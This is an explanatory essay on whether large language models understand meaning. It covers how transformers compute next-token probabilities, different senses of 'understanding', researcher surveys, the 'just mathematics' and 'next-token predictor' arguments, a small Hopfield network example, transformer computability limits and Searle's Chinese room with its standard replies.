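# Whether language models understand meaning, and whether "just mathematics" shows that they do not

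## What a language model computes, and what "understanding" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and reason. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued for years over whether these models understand language, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. People often argue that they don't because a language model does arithmetic on lists of numbers, and arithmetic does not understand anything. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of the arithmetic and some care with the word "understand", which people use for at least five different things.

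### One sentence through a model

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) uses the example sentence "the cat sat on the mat". Suppose a model receives all of it except the last word.

Software first splits the text into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so the number for "cat" contains no information about cats.

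The network then replaces each label with a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. These vectors are less arbitrary than the labels because training shapes them, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. At this stage, though, a word has the same vector in every sentence.

The vectors pass through a long stack of processing steps called layers, which add context. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer first uses attention to mix information between tokens. For every token, the network computes a relevance score for each token up to that point, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends information from those tokens into the vector in those proportions. A second step then transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector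 may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. In the cat sentence, the vector at the final "the" might draw heavily on "sat" and "on". By the last layer, it carries much information about what could plausibly come next.

The network uses that final vector to compute one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 5 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 1 for "moon", their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.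 The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat, given "the") × P(sat, given "the cat").

Older language models got such probabilities by counting how often word sequences occurred. Schüle notes that a full table for ten consecutive words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, could need 10⁵⁰ separate numbers, so these models typically looked back only about three words. A neural network computes its probabilities instead of looking them up, and it can do so even for sequences absent from its training text.

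### Weights, activations and training

This calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the network turns input into output and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are temporary values that the network computes for each input, such as the vector at the final "the".

Training starts with nearly random weights. The network predicts the next token of a real text, and a loss function measures the error, normally as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In the invented example, the loss is about 0.14 if the text continues with "mat" and about 4.1 if it continues with "moon". An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, this stage often uses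 trillions of words from websites, books, articles and other sources.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) remarks that the public showed no interest in GPT-3, a base model, and was then astonished by the version that became ChatGPT. The difference was post-training, which further adjusts the same weights using chosen examples of good responses, human ratings of the model's answers, or answers that a program can check. Researchers disagree about how much this changes the model. Schüle holds that post-training mostly steers the output and leaves a model's grasp of word meaning largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued, on the contrary, that training on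 human preferences can give a model's internal states a function that concerns the world and not only text.

Many current models also produce reasoning text before they answer. They generate it one token at a time, like any other text, but each new token becomes part of the input for those that follow, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Asked for 17 × 24, it can first produce 340 and 68 and then add them, instead of doing the whole calculation in a single pass through its layers. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that such text improves performance on logic and relational reasoning tasks. They also note that many of the strongest models now convert images and audio into tokens, so "trained only on text" no longer describes all of them.

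### Five questions behind one word

To ask whether a model's *output has content* is to ask whether the words on the screen mean anything. Philosophers approach this question by distinguishing syntax, which in their broad sense is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, from semantics, which is what the symbols mean. The calculation above uses only form, since the network processes token 71 according to its number and its neighbours. John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person follows rules for manipulating symbols without knowing the language, to try to show that syntax alone never produces semantics.

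*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion on different grounds. Any expression can be interpreted in many ways, so something has to determine which interpretation applies. When a person writes "bank", their intention determines whether it means the side of a river or a lender. On this argument, language models lack intentions and the other attitudes that could determine an interpretation, so their sentences mean nothing.

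A natural reply is that the output's meaning comes from outside the model. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. A person's thought about Napoleon has original intentionality, because it is about Napoleon without anyone having to interpret it. A road sign has derived intentionality, because it is about the bend ahead only because people put up such signs and read them. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald that language models are a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from the human writing in the training data. Emma Borg likewise grants meaning to the output while denying the model original intentionality. But a cookbook contains meaningful sentences and understands nothing about cooking, so meaningful output alone does not establish that a model understands anything.

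*Reference* is narrower than content. It is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out, as "Napoleon" picks out one particular man. A phrase can have content without reference, as "perpetual motion machine" does, because no such machine exists. Someone could therefore accept that a model has mastered how concepts relate to one another and still doubt that its words refer to things in the world.

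Besides looking at a network's output, we can ask whether its activations *represent* anything. In this sense, an activation represents something if it carries information about it, is there so that the network can use that information, and can be wrong. Even if some activations meet these conditions, they might represent only facts about language. Millière and Buckner point out that a network could represent that the subject of a sentence is plural without representing anything beyond the text.

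Understanding can also mean *ability*. Someone who understands how a bicycle works can usually explain it, spot the fault in a broken one, and say what would happen if the chain were longer. Researchers can test, at least in part, whether a model can do the corresponding things, and they don't need a theory of meaning to do so.

The last sense of "understanding" involves *feeling*. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, the mother means that the girl has not felt it, even if she knows the word. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, take this example from Stephen Turner and report that philosophers disagree on whether understanding requires consciousness. They also note, as a reason for caution, that people's sense of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have.

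### Accounts based on ability and accounts based on models

Even with meaning and feeling set aside, researchers disagree about what understanding is. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that disputes about current systems often come less from conflicting evidence than from different assumptions about the criteria for understanding. Chen and colleagues sort the criteria into two main families. On an ability-based account, to understand something is to perform well with it. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what the system has inside, for example an internal model whose structure matches that of the thing understood. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, as summarised by Keller and Eisenmann, define understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are internal models of outside things and of the self, together with the relations among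 them. Their definition is closer to the model-based account.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, so three seconds gives about 44 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, and on one test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83%. If understanding is the same thing as the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but someone who examines how the programs work will say that only EQUATION grasps how distance depends on time.

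The example is less clear-cut than it looks, as Chen and colleagues note. Given a time that is not in the table, such as two and a half seconds, LOOK-UP fails while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. An ability-based account that requires success on new cases therefore favours EQUATION too. The conflict is sharpest for people who treat one fixed test as the whole of the relevant ability.

Real systems can also do well on one account of understanding and badly on another. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) reports an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. Its directions were accurate 99% of the time, which is an excellent result on a simple ability-based account. But Chen and colleagues write that the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible configurations. On a model-based account, that counts heavily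 against saying that the model understood the city's layout. The evidence about the map was indirect, because it came from sequences of the model's predictions rather than from its activations.

A system can also represent something correctly and still fail to use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Few people would say that this person understands the law, so some philosophers require both the right internal representation and the ability to use it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable connection between that model and its target, and reliable prediction. He thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured and too weakly unified to reach the scientific ideal.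 Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, ask whether sound internal mechanisms are active when they should be and control the output. They argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, so a model can answer well by using shallow tricks or badly because other mechanisms overrode a sound one.

Either family can include extra conditions about history or conscious experience. History can matter because, if an image classifier sorts pictures into "class 949", we can't tell from its internal features or its score that the class is about strawberries. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at what the training pictures showed. They also ask people to specify which system they mean, since the answer may differ for a trained network alone, the same network with a search engine, and the network together with its human user.

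A high score on a bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands law, partly because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge and abilities. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored in the top tenth, but we can't assume from a machine's score that it has the same knowledge and abilities.

### Who holds what

Queloz and Beckmann divide the participants into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" freely apply words like "understand" to language models. "Deflationists" want to describe the models only in statistical or mathematical terms. Queloz and Beckmann include Emily Bender in this camp, a co-author of the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". "Indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the output is good. Queloz and Beckmann reject all three positions, and many other people don't fit neatly into any of them. For example, *Beyond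 World Models* (2025) quotes Andrew Ng, who said in 2023 that there was no agreed scientific test for understanding, but that he was comfortable saying that language models understand the world "to some extent".

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling language. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had access to images or other non-text data. For text-only models, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of this variation may reflect different uses of the word.

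Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected 303 complete survey responses between November 2024 and January 2025. 29% of respondents agreed that the systems of the time were intelligent. When asked which features those systems lacked, 63% ticked consciousness and 36% ticked understanding. Højer and colleagues interpret the second figure as a shift from the even split in 2022, but the two results are hard to compare. The earlier question was about what some model could do in principle, while the later one was about what existing systems lacked, and respondents who didn't tick understanding may have been unsure. Few of the respondents were philosophers, and the models have improved a great deal since.

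In Højer and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents also said that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Mitchell made a similar point about machines in an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), arguing that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that researchers should probe it with methods psychologists already use on babies and animals.

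## Whether "it is just mathematics" rules out understanding

Many people think there is no need to test language models with the laborious methods psychologists use on babies and animals. In their view, knowing that a model works by doing arithmetic is enough to know that it understands nothing.

The claim comes in several versions. According to Eye magazine, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna suggest replacing the term "AI" with phrases such as "mathy maths". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* quotes the biologist Michael Levin imitating engineers who say of their systems, "I make them, I know what they do, it's just linear algebra". The 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, in a passage Bender quotes in *Stochastic Parrots*, says that a language model stitches word forms together according to probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning". *Taming AI Bots* (2023)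 argues that pretraining keeps the information a network needs to predict the next token and as little other information as possible, and concludes that there is "no meaning to be found in a pre-trained LLM" (large language model).

Some people accept this description of language models without concluding that the models don't understand meaning. Murray Shanahan, quoted at length in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), calls it an engineering fact that a language model does next-token prediction. He adds that, remarkably, this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

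The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, uses the term "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing a system with the word "just", as in "justa function approximator" or "justa gigantic autocomplete". He complains that people use such phrases to answer both what AI will be able to do and whether it truly thinks, which are separate questions.

The reasoning is much older than computers. In the *Monadology* of 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He argued that the visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. Someone who looked inside a language model in the same way would find weights, activations and sums.

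Leibniz concluded from this that perception belongs to simple substances without parts and never to a machine. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see cells passing chemicals to one another, so the same argument implies that brains don't perceive either. Leibniz could accept that because he did not believe that matter perceives. But most people who say "just mathematics" today believe that brains understand things. If they want to use the mill argument against computers, they have to explain why it doesn't work equally well against brains.

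### The missing premise

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Arithmetic completely describes what a language model does.
2. That description contains nothing about meaning or understanding.
3. Therefore, a language model does not understand anything.

The argument that language models don't understand meaning because they are "just mathematics" depends on the premise that anything missing from a complete description of a system's smallest working parts is also missing from the system. People rarely state this premise, and it is false. Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of a piano in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Someone could describe every hammer and string without using the word "harmony", and the piano would still produce harmony.

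Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a system can't have some cognitive capacity simply because what it does can also be described in less abstract, less flattering terms. They accept that the argument would work if the critic also had evidence that a system of that kind can't have the capacity.

A defender could narrow the premise. We can work out from the hammers and strings which notes will sound together, but perhaps we could never work out from arithmetic that something understands. Leibniz's wording suggests something like this, since he says that nothing in the mill *explains* a perception, not just that the visitor doesn't see one.

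How plausible the narrower premise is depends on what we mean by "understanding". If understanding is an ability, the premise is false, because we can run the arithmetic and check whether the answers are right, including answers to new questions. The premise is much more plausible for feeling, since it is hard to see how any amount of arithmetic could produce an experience, and Leibniz was writing about perception. But a defender who relies on this sense needs a separate argument about feeling, because the fact that the machine does arithmetic no longer settles the question by itself.

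### Two meanings of "just"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity. "A language model is just mathematics" can mean that mathematics completely describes how the model operates, or that the model is nothing more than mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word "deepity" for a sentence that is true but unimportant on one reading and would be important if it were true on another. Listeners tend to accept the important reading because the other one is true. The Algorithmic Bridge applies the term to "AI is just linear algebra" and compares that claim to dismissing *Anna Karenina* as ink on paper.

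The essay ends by claiming we know that AI, whatever it is, isn't just linear algebra. This goes too far, because the essay says a few paragraphs earlier that nobody knows what does or doesn't emerge when so many small elements interact. If so, the view that AI is nothing more than linear algebra is unproven but could still be right.

The phrase "just mathematics" also confuses a mathematical function with the machine that computes it. A function is an abstract object with no location, while a running language model is a set of chips whose voltages change from moment to moment. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, calls an AI a physical machine whose workings mathematics can describe. Mathematics also describes the orbit of Jupiter, which is still a physical object. Numbers surely can't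 understand anything, but the question is whether the machine, or the process that runs on it, can.

### A matrix that repairs a pattern

The physicist John Hopfield published a network design in 1982. A very small version of it, far simpler than a language model, shows that a correct low-level description can leave out a lot, and that we gain little by adding a higher-level one.

The network stores the pattern p = (1, −1, 1, −1) in the 4 × 4 matrix W = ppᵀ − I, which contains the product of every pair of entries of p, with zeros on the diagonal. The rows of W are (0, −1, 1, −1), (−1, 0, −1, 1), (1, −1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 0). Given an input s, the network multiplies W by s and keeps only the signs of the result, which gives sign(Ws).

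Flipping the sign of the last entry of p gives s = (1, −1, 1, 1). The last row of W then gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = −3, and the whole product is Ws = (1, −1, 1, −3). The signs of these entries are (1, −1, 1, −1), which is p again. A further update changes nothing. The network also restores p if any other single entry is flipped instead.

The network's computation is only a matrix multiplication followed by a check of the signs. This description is compatible with another correct one, that the network stores a pattern and repairs damaged copies of it.

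(Matrix multiplication alone could not do the job. A purely linear operation that sent p and all four damaged copies to p would have to send the difference between p and each damaged copy to zero. Every possible input is a combination of those four differences, so the operation would send everything to zero, including p. Language models depend on non-linear steps too, since a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix. "Just linear algebra" is therefore not quite accurate even as a low-level description.)

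The input (−1, 1, −1, −1) is harder to interpret. Here Ws = (−1, 1, −1, 3), so the network arrives at (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is −p. This corrects a single error if the aim was to recover −p, but if the aim was to recover p, the input had three wrong entries and the network changed the only right one. We can't determine the aim from W, because the minus signs cancel when −p is stored, which gives exactly the same matrix. Of the sixteen possible inputs, five end at p and five at −p. The other six differ from p in exactly two places, and each makes the network alternate between two opposite patterns for as long as the updates continue.

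Calling any of this "correction" assumes a standard for what the result should have been, and where a language model could get such a standard is a separate question. The arithmetic also doesn't determine what p is about. Its four entries might record black and white pixels, a patient's answers to four yes-or-no questions, or nothing at all.

### Levels of description

Cognitive scientists have a standard way to separate such descriptions. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers which representations and steps it uses to solve the problem. The implementation level covers how a physical thing carries out those steps.

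The computational description of the small network is that it returns whichever of p and −p is closer to the input, if either is. The algorithm is to replace each entry with the sign of a weighted sum of the others. The implementation might be a chip or a person with a pencil. A different algorithm could count the mismatches with p and with −p and copy the closer one, and it would give the same answers for the ten inputs that are closer to one pattern than the other.

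In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies Marr's scheme to language models. Next-token prediction describes the computational level, and matrix multiplication on parallel hardware describes the implementation. Kelly thinks researchers still lack a good account of the algorithms in between. Kelly compares describing language models as "pattern matching" to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river forms the drainage system it does.

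"It is just mathematics" leaves out a system's algorithm, which matters for understanding. Mathematics describes LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the table and the formula for falling objects, equally well, but their algorithms differ. Calling a language model "just mathematics" therefore doesn't show which of the two it resembles. Kelly does not conclude that it resembles EQUATION. On Kelly's account, a model can encode patterns of reasoning "without occupying the epistemic position of a reasoner", and an internal representation of spatial relations would not automatically amount to understanding space.

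### "Just a next-token predictor"

In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner use "redescription fallacy" for the more specific inference that, because developers pretrain language models to predict the next token, the models only predict tokens and therefore can't reason. They object that this ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of the resulting system. The first objection doesn't apply to base models, which have had no post-training, but the second applies to every language model.

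Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, joke that if language models are just next-token predictors, then human beings are "just next-child producers", because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even though selection for reproduction shaped the brain they are using. Hussain and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been much richer than a collection of text. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated mind, but not whether next-token prediction has done so.

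The same confusion weakens the argument in *Taming AI Bots*. Suppose a text reads, "Anna put the key in the blue box. Tom moved it to the red box. The key is now in the". A network that reliably predicts the right color across many such stories needs some way to track what moved where. Training for prediction doesn't push the network to discard that information. The claim that the network keeps only what helps with prediction doesn't settle whether this information amounts to meaning, because a great deal can help with prediction.

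Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone who wants a reductive description of a language model would stop at "next-token predictor". At a lower level the network is only a number cruncher, and nothing in its calculations refers specifically to tokens. They answer that what a thing is for depends on what people developed it to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after its manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues say it remains a water displacer, because its makers developed the formula to displace water and have hardly changed it since. By this rule, training a network to predict the next token makes it more than a number cruncher, and post-training it to answer questions makes it more than a next-token predictor.

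They also argue that the reduction loses explanations. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and only the second can say how to whisk an egg. A reductionist might answer that the training data explains the difference. That seems right to me, but describing the data as text *about baseball* already goes beyond describing tokens.

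The label is also a poor guide to what a deployed system can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that current models work by predicting the next token, but points out that the predicted tokens can be commands to other software, whose results then become part of the next input. GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to genetics databases in this way, scored 0.83 on a genomics test. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

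Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more careful position than the slogans. She offers an alternative to claims that language models reason, hypothesizing that the system models the distribution of word forms and outputs likely next words, and that the people who test it misread the result as reasoning. She adds that claims about capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its good results. Her hypothesis concerns what happens inside the models, and evidence can count for or against it. Hussain and colleagues also exempt theoretical arguments about form and meaning, including Searle's, from their criticism, because those arguments include an account of what the models supposedly lack.

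### "You are just chemistry"

The most common retort is that human beings are just chemistry. Levin says this to his imaginary engineers, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds that mere chemistry landed on the moon. The retort requires only that people understand things even though a chemical description of the brain contains nothing about understanding. It doesn't require the brain to be a computer, an idea Bender regards as one more in a series of metaphors that once included hydraulic machinery and the piano. The comparison in Astral Codex Ten between predicting tokens and predicting sensations assumes more than the retort does, because it relies on a particular theory of how brains learn.

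The history of biology gives some support to the retort. Vitalists believed that living things depend on something beyond ordinary matter. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics, who thought the growth of plants from seeds was "infinitely different from any possible result of the fortuitous concourse of atoms". Friedrich Wöhler had already synthesized urea, a product of living bodies, in 1828, although some historians think this did little to end vitalism. Biologists later found the mechanisms, such as DNA and the sliding fibres in muscle. This history is a reason to think that mundane parts could be enough for understanding too. But nobody has yet given a comparable account of understanding, so the history gives no reason to think that a particular machine has those parts in the right arrangement.

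One objection to comparing a model's mathematics with a brain's chemistry is that chemical reactions make things happen, whereas mathematics only describes what happens. This is correct, but it doesn't help the original argument. Brain chemistry corresponds to the electronics in the chips, which also make things happen, and the model's arithmetic corresponds to the equations neuroscientists use to describe neurons. If having a mathematical description ruled out understanding, it would rule it out for brains too.

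A critic can add that a language model's electronics seem to matter only because they carry out the right arithmetic, since engineers can move the model to different chips and still call it the same model. A brain's chemistry might matter in its own right, and a simulation of it might leave out understanding, just as a simulated storm gets nothing wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the question is whether understanding is more like a storm or more like addition. Some philosophers would object even to the claim about calculation, because they hold that what a machine computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Pointing out that the machine does arithmetic does not settle these disputes.

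The retort that a brain is just chemistry does not show that language models understand meaning, because chemistry also describes soup. The fact that a system consists of simple parts is no evidence for or against understanding.

### What is left for meaning to explain?

A better argument doesn't depend on the false premise about absence. Anyone who has a model's weights and its input can calculate the probability of every possible next token without asking what a single word means. If the arithmetic already predicts every output, we don't need meaning to explain the outputs, and we have no reason to believe in it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a similar problem about minds and brains. If physical causes are enough to produce everything a body does, it is hard to see what mental causes could add.

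One reply is that this argument would also rule out human understanding, since the physics of a speaker's brain and surroundings is in principle enough to predict the speaker's words. The critic can answer that each of us has other grounds for believing that we mean things, because we are aware of our own thoughts, whereas with a language model we have only the outputs and the internal numbers, and the arithmetic accounts for both.

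A more useful reply is that predicting what a network does is different from explaining it. We can predict where each of the small network's sixteen inputs goes by doing sixteen calculations. We can explain why five of those inputs end at p by saying that the network moves towards the closer of two stored patterns, and from this we can also work out what would happen if we stored a different pattern. The calculations contain the same facts, but they don't show what the five inputs have in common.

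This justifies higher-level explanations but doesn't yet show that they need meaning, because the explanation "moves towards the closer pattern" doesn't include what the patterns stand for. We might need meaning to explain success. Suppose a model gives someone directions across Manhattan. The arithmetic explains why it produced the words "turn left", but not why a person who turns left reaches the right address. To explain that, we have to refer to the streets and some relation between them and the model or its text.

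The critic can reply that the network succeeds because the people who wrote its training data knew the streets. A network can also give good directions without containing a good map, as Vafa and colleagues' experiment suggests. Whether meaning helps explain what a language model does therefore depends on what its internal states track and how the network uses them, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

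That work remains even though the "just mathematics" argument fails. Hussain and colleagues say they offer no positive case for cognition in language models, and Grzankowski and colleagues leave aside whether the models are sensitive to meaning. Nearly every reply above also applies to the network with four entries, which nobody thinks understands anything. That network can also run on a physical machine, and it has a higher-level description that explains things the sums don't.

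### What the mathematics does establish

The mathematics doesn't settle whether models understand, but it does show a limit on what they can respond to. A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. So if two situations produce identical input, the model can't respond to the difference between them. For example, a model that receives only a typed question about whether the user's front door is open may guess correctly, but it has no access to the door.

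There are also proofs about what a transformer can compute. Millière and Buckner note that transformers cannot solve some problems unless developers change the architecture or the way the model produces its answers. The basic reason is that each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another does not grow with the length of the input.

Some of these proofs concern simplified designs. In 2020 Michael Hahn studied transformers in which each attention step takes information from only one token. He proved that no such transformer can determine whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s for strings of every length. Real models blend information from many tokens, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

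William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later studied a more realistic transformer design, whose numbers have limited precision. They proved that in one pass it can solve only problems that a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ can also solve. Complexity theorists generally believe that these circuits can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. If this is true, no such transformer can do it in one pass for series of every length, although a large enough one could handle any particular length.

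A model that reasons in text can write down the position of the cups after each swap. It then needs to work out only one more swap at a time, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. People use the same method. Someone who glances for a second at a list of two hundred swaps can't say where the cups end up, but can work it out with a pencil. They understand what a swap is in both cases.

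## The Chinese room: whether following rules for symbols can be understanding

A person with a pencil can carry out a calculation without knowing what it is about. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the person following the instructions didn't need to know the game, or even that strings such as "N–QB7" were chess moves. John Searle used a similar set-up to argue that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

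### Inside the room

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to claims about programs written by Roger Schank's group at Yale. These programs answered questions about short stories using a "script", a store of background information about situations such as eating in a restaurant. For example, if a man in a story is served a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, Schank's program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. Some people concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

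Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. Rules in English tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a "script", a "story" and "questions", the rules a "program", and the characters he returns "answers". They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time, the programmers write such good rules, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's.

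The person also answers questions about English stories. His answers are equally good in both languages, but in English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which squiggle follows which. Searle infers that a computer running the program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, because it has nothing that the person lacks. He also infers, more cautiously, that nobody has given any reason to think such programs contribute to human understanding.

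Some critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, and says that he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he says that he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and that the computer, like his car, understands nothing.

### The argument from syntax and semantics

Searle later reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion. In the version that Searle (1990) gives in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, it runs roughly as follows:

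1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, a program alone does not amount to a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the room is meant to support. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, estimate that this premise provides 90 percent of the support for the conclusion, because the two are almost the same. People who expect the right program to produce meaning already reject the premise, so Searle can't assume it when arguing with them.

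The first premise, that programs are purely formal, is true of a program that isn't running, but a running computer is a physical machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers parodied the argument this way: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could answer that the crumbliness comes from flour and heat, and that the same recipe carried out with sand produces no cake. Believers in strong AI can't explain understanding by the computer's materials, because they hold that a program produces a mind whatever the computer is made of. They have to say that understanding, unlike crumbliness, depends only on how the parts are organised.

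### The systems reply

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone offered him a hamburger in Chinese, he might accept without knowing he had been offered food. He adds that if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding too, since it can also be described as processing information.

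Even if Searle memorised the rules, something in him might understand Chinese though he doesn't, because a person can lack an ability that something inside the person has. In an example from Jack Copeland, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us can solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that the Chinese answers aren't Searle's. If people outside ask in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the answers needn't be true of him. One program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's.

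But what reason do we have to believe in this other mind, apart from the good answers? Searle complains that his critics assume good answers are enough, which is what he disputes. This is a fair complaint, and the systems reply provides no evidence that the room understands Chinese. But it does show that the man's ignorance, which the original argument relied on, is poor evidence that the room doesn't.

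### The robot reply

The man who accepts a hamburger without knowing it seems to need some link between his symbols and hamburgers, so some critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to match. He also says that critics who give this reply concede that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

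The concession matters to believers in strong AI, but not to someone who asks only whether some machine containing a computer could understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor objected that a man sitting between the camera and the motors may be the wrong kind of link. Another kind of link might work, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was.

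Searle's deeper reason for rejecting the robot reply concerns the kind of content he has in mind. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers 1992) explains that a brain would have this content even in a vat, cut off from its surroundings. Connecting a computer to hamburgers can't supply such content. Philosophers who think that reference depends on contact with the world can reject this conception of content, so the robot reply is still a serious option for them.

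### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the computer still doesn't understand, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

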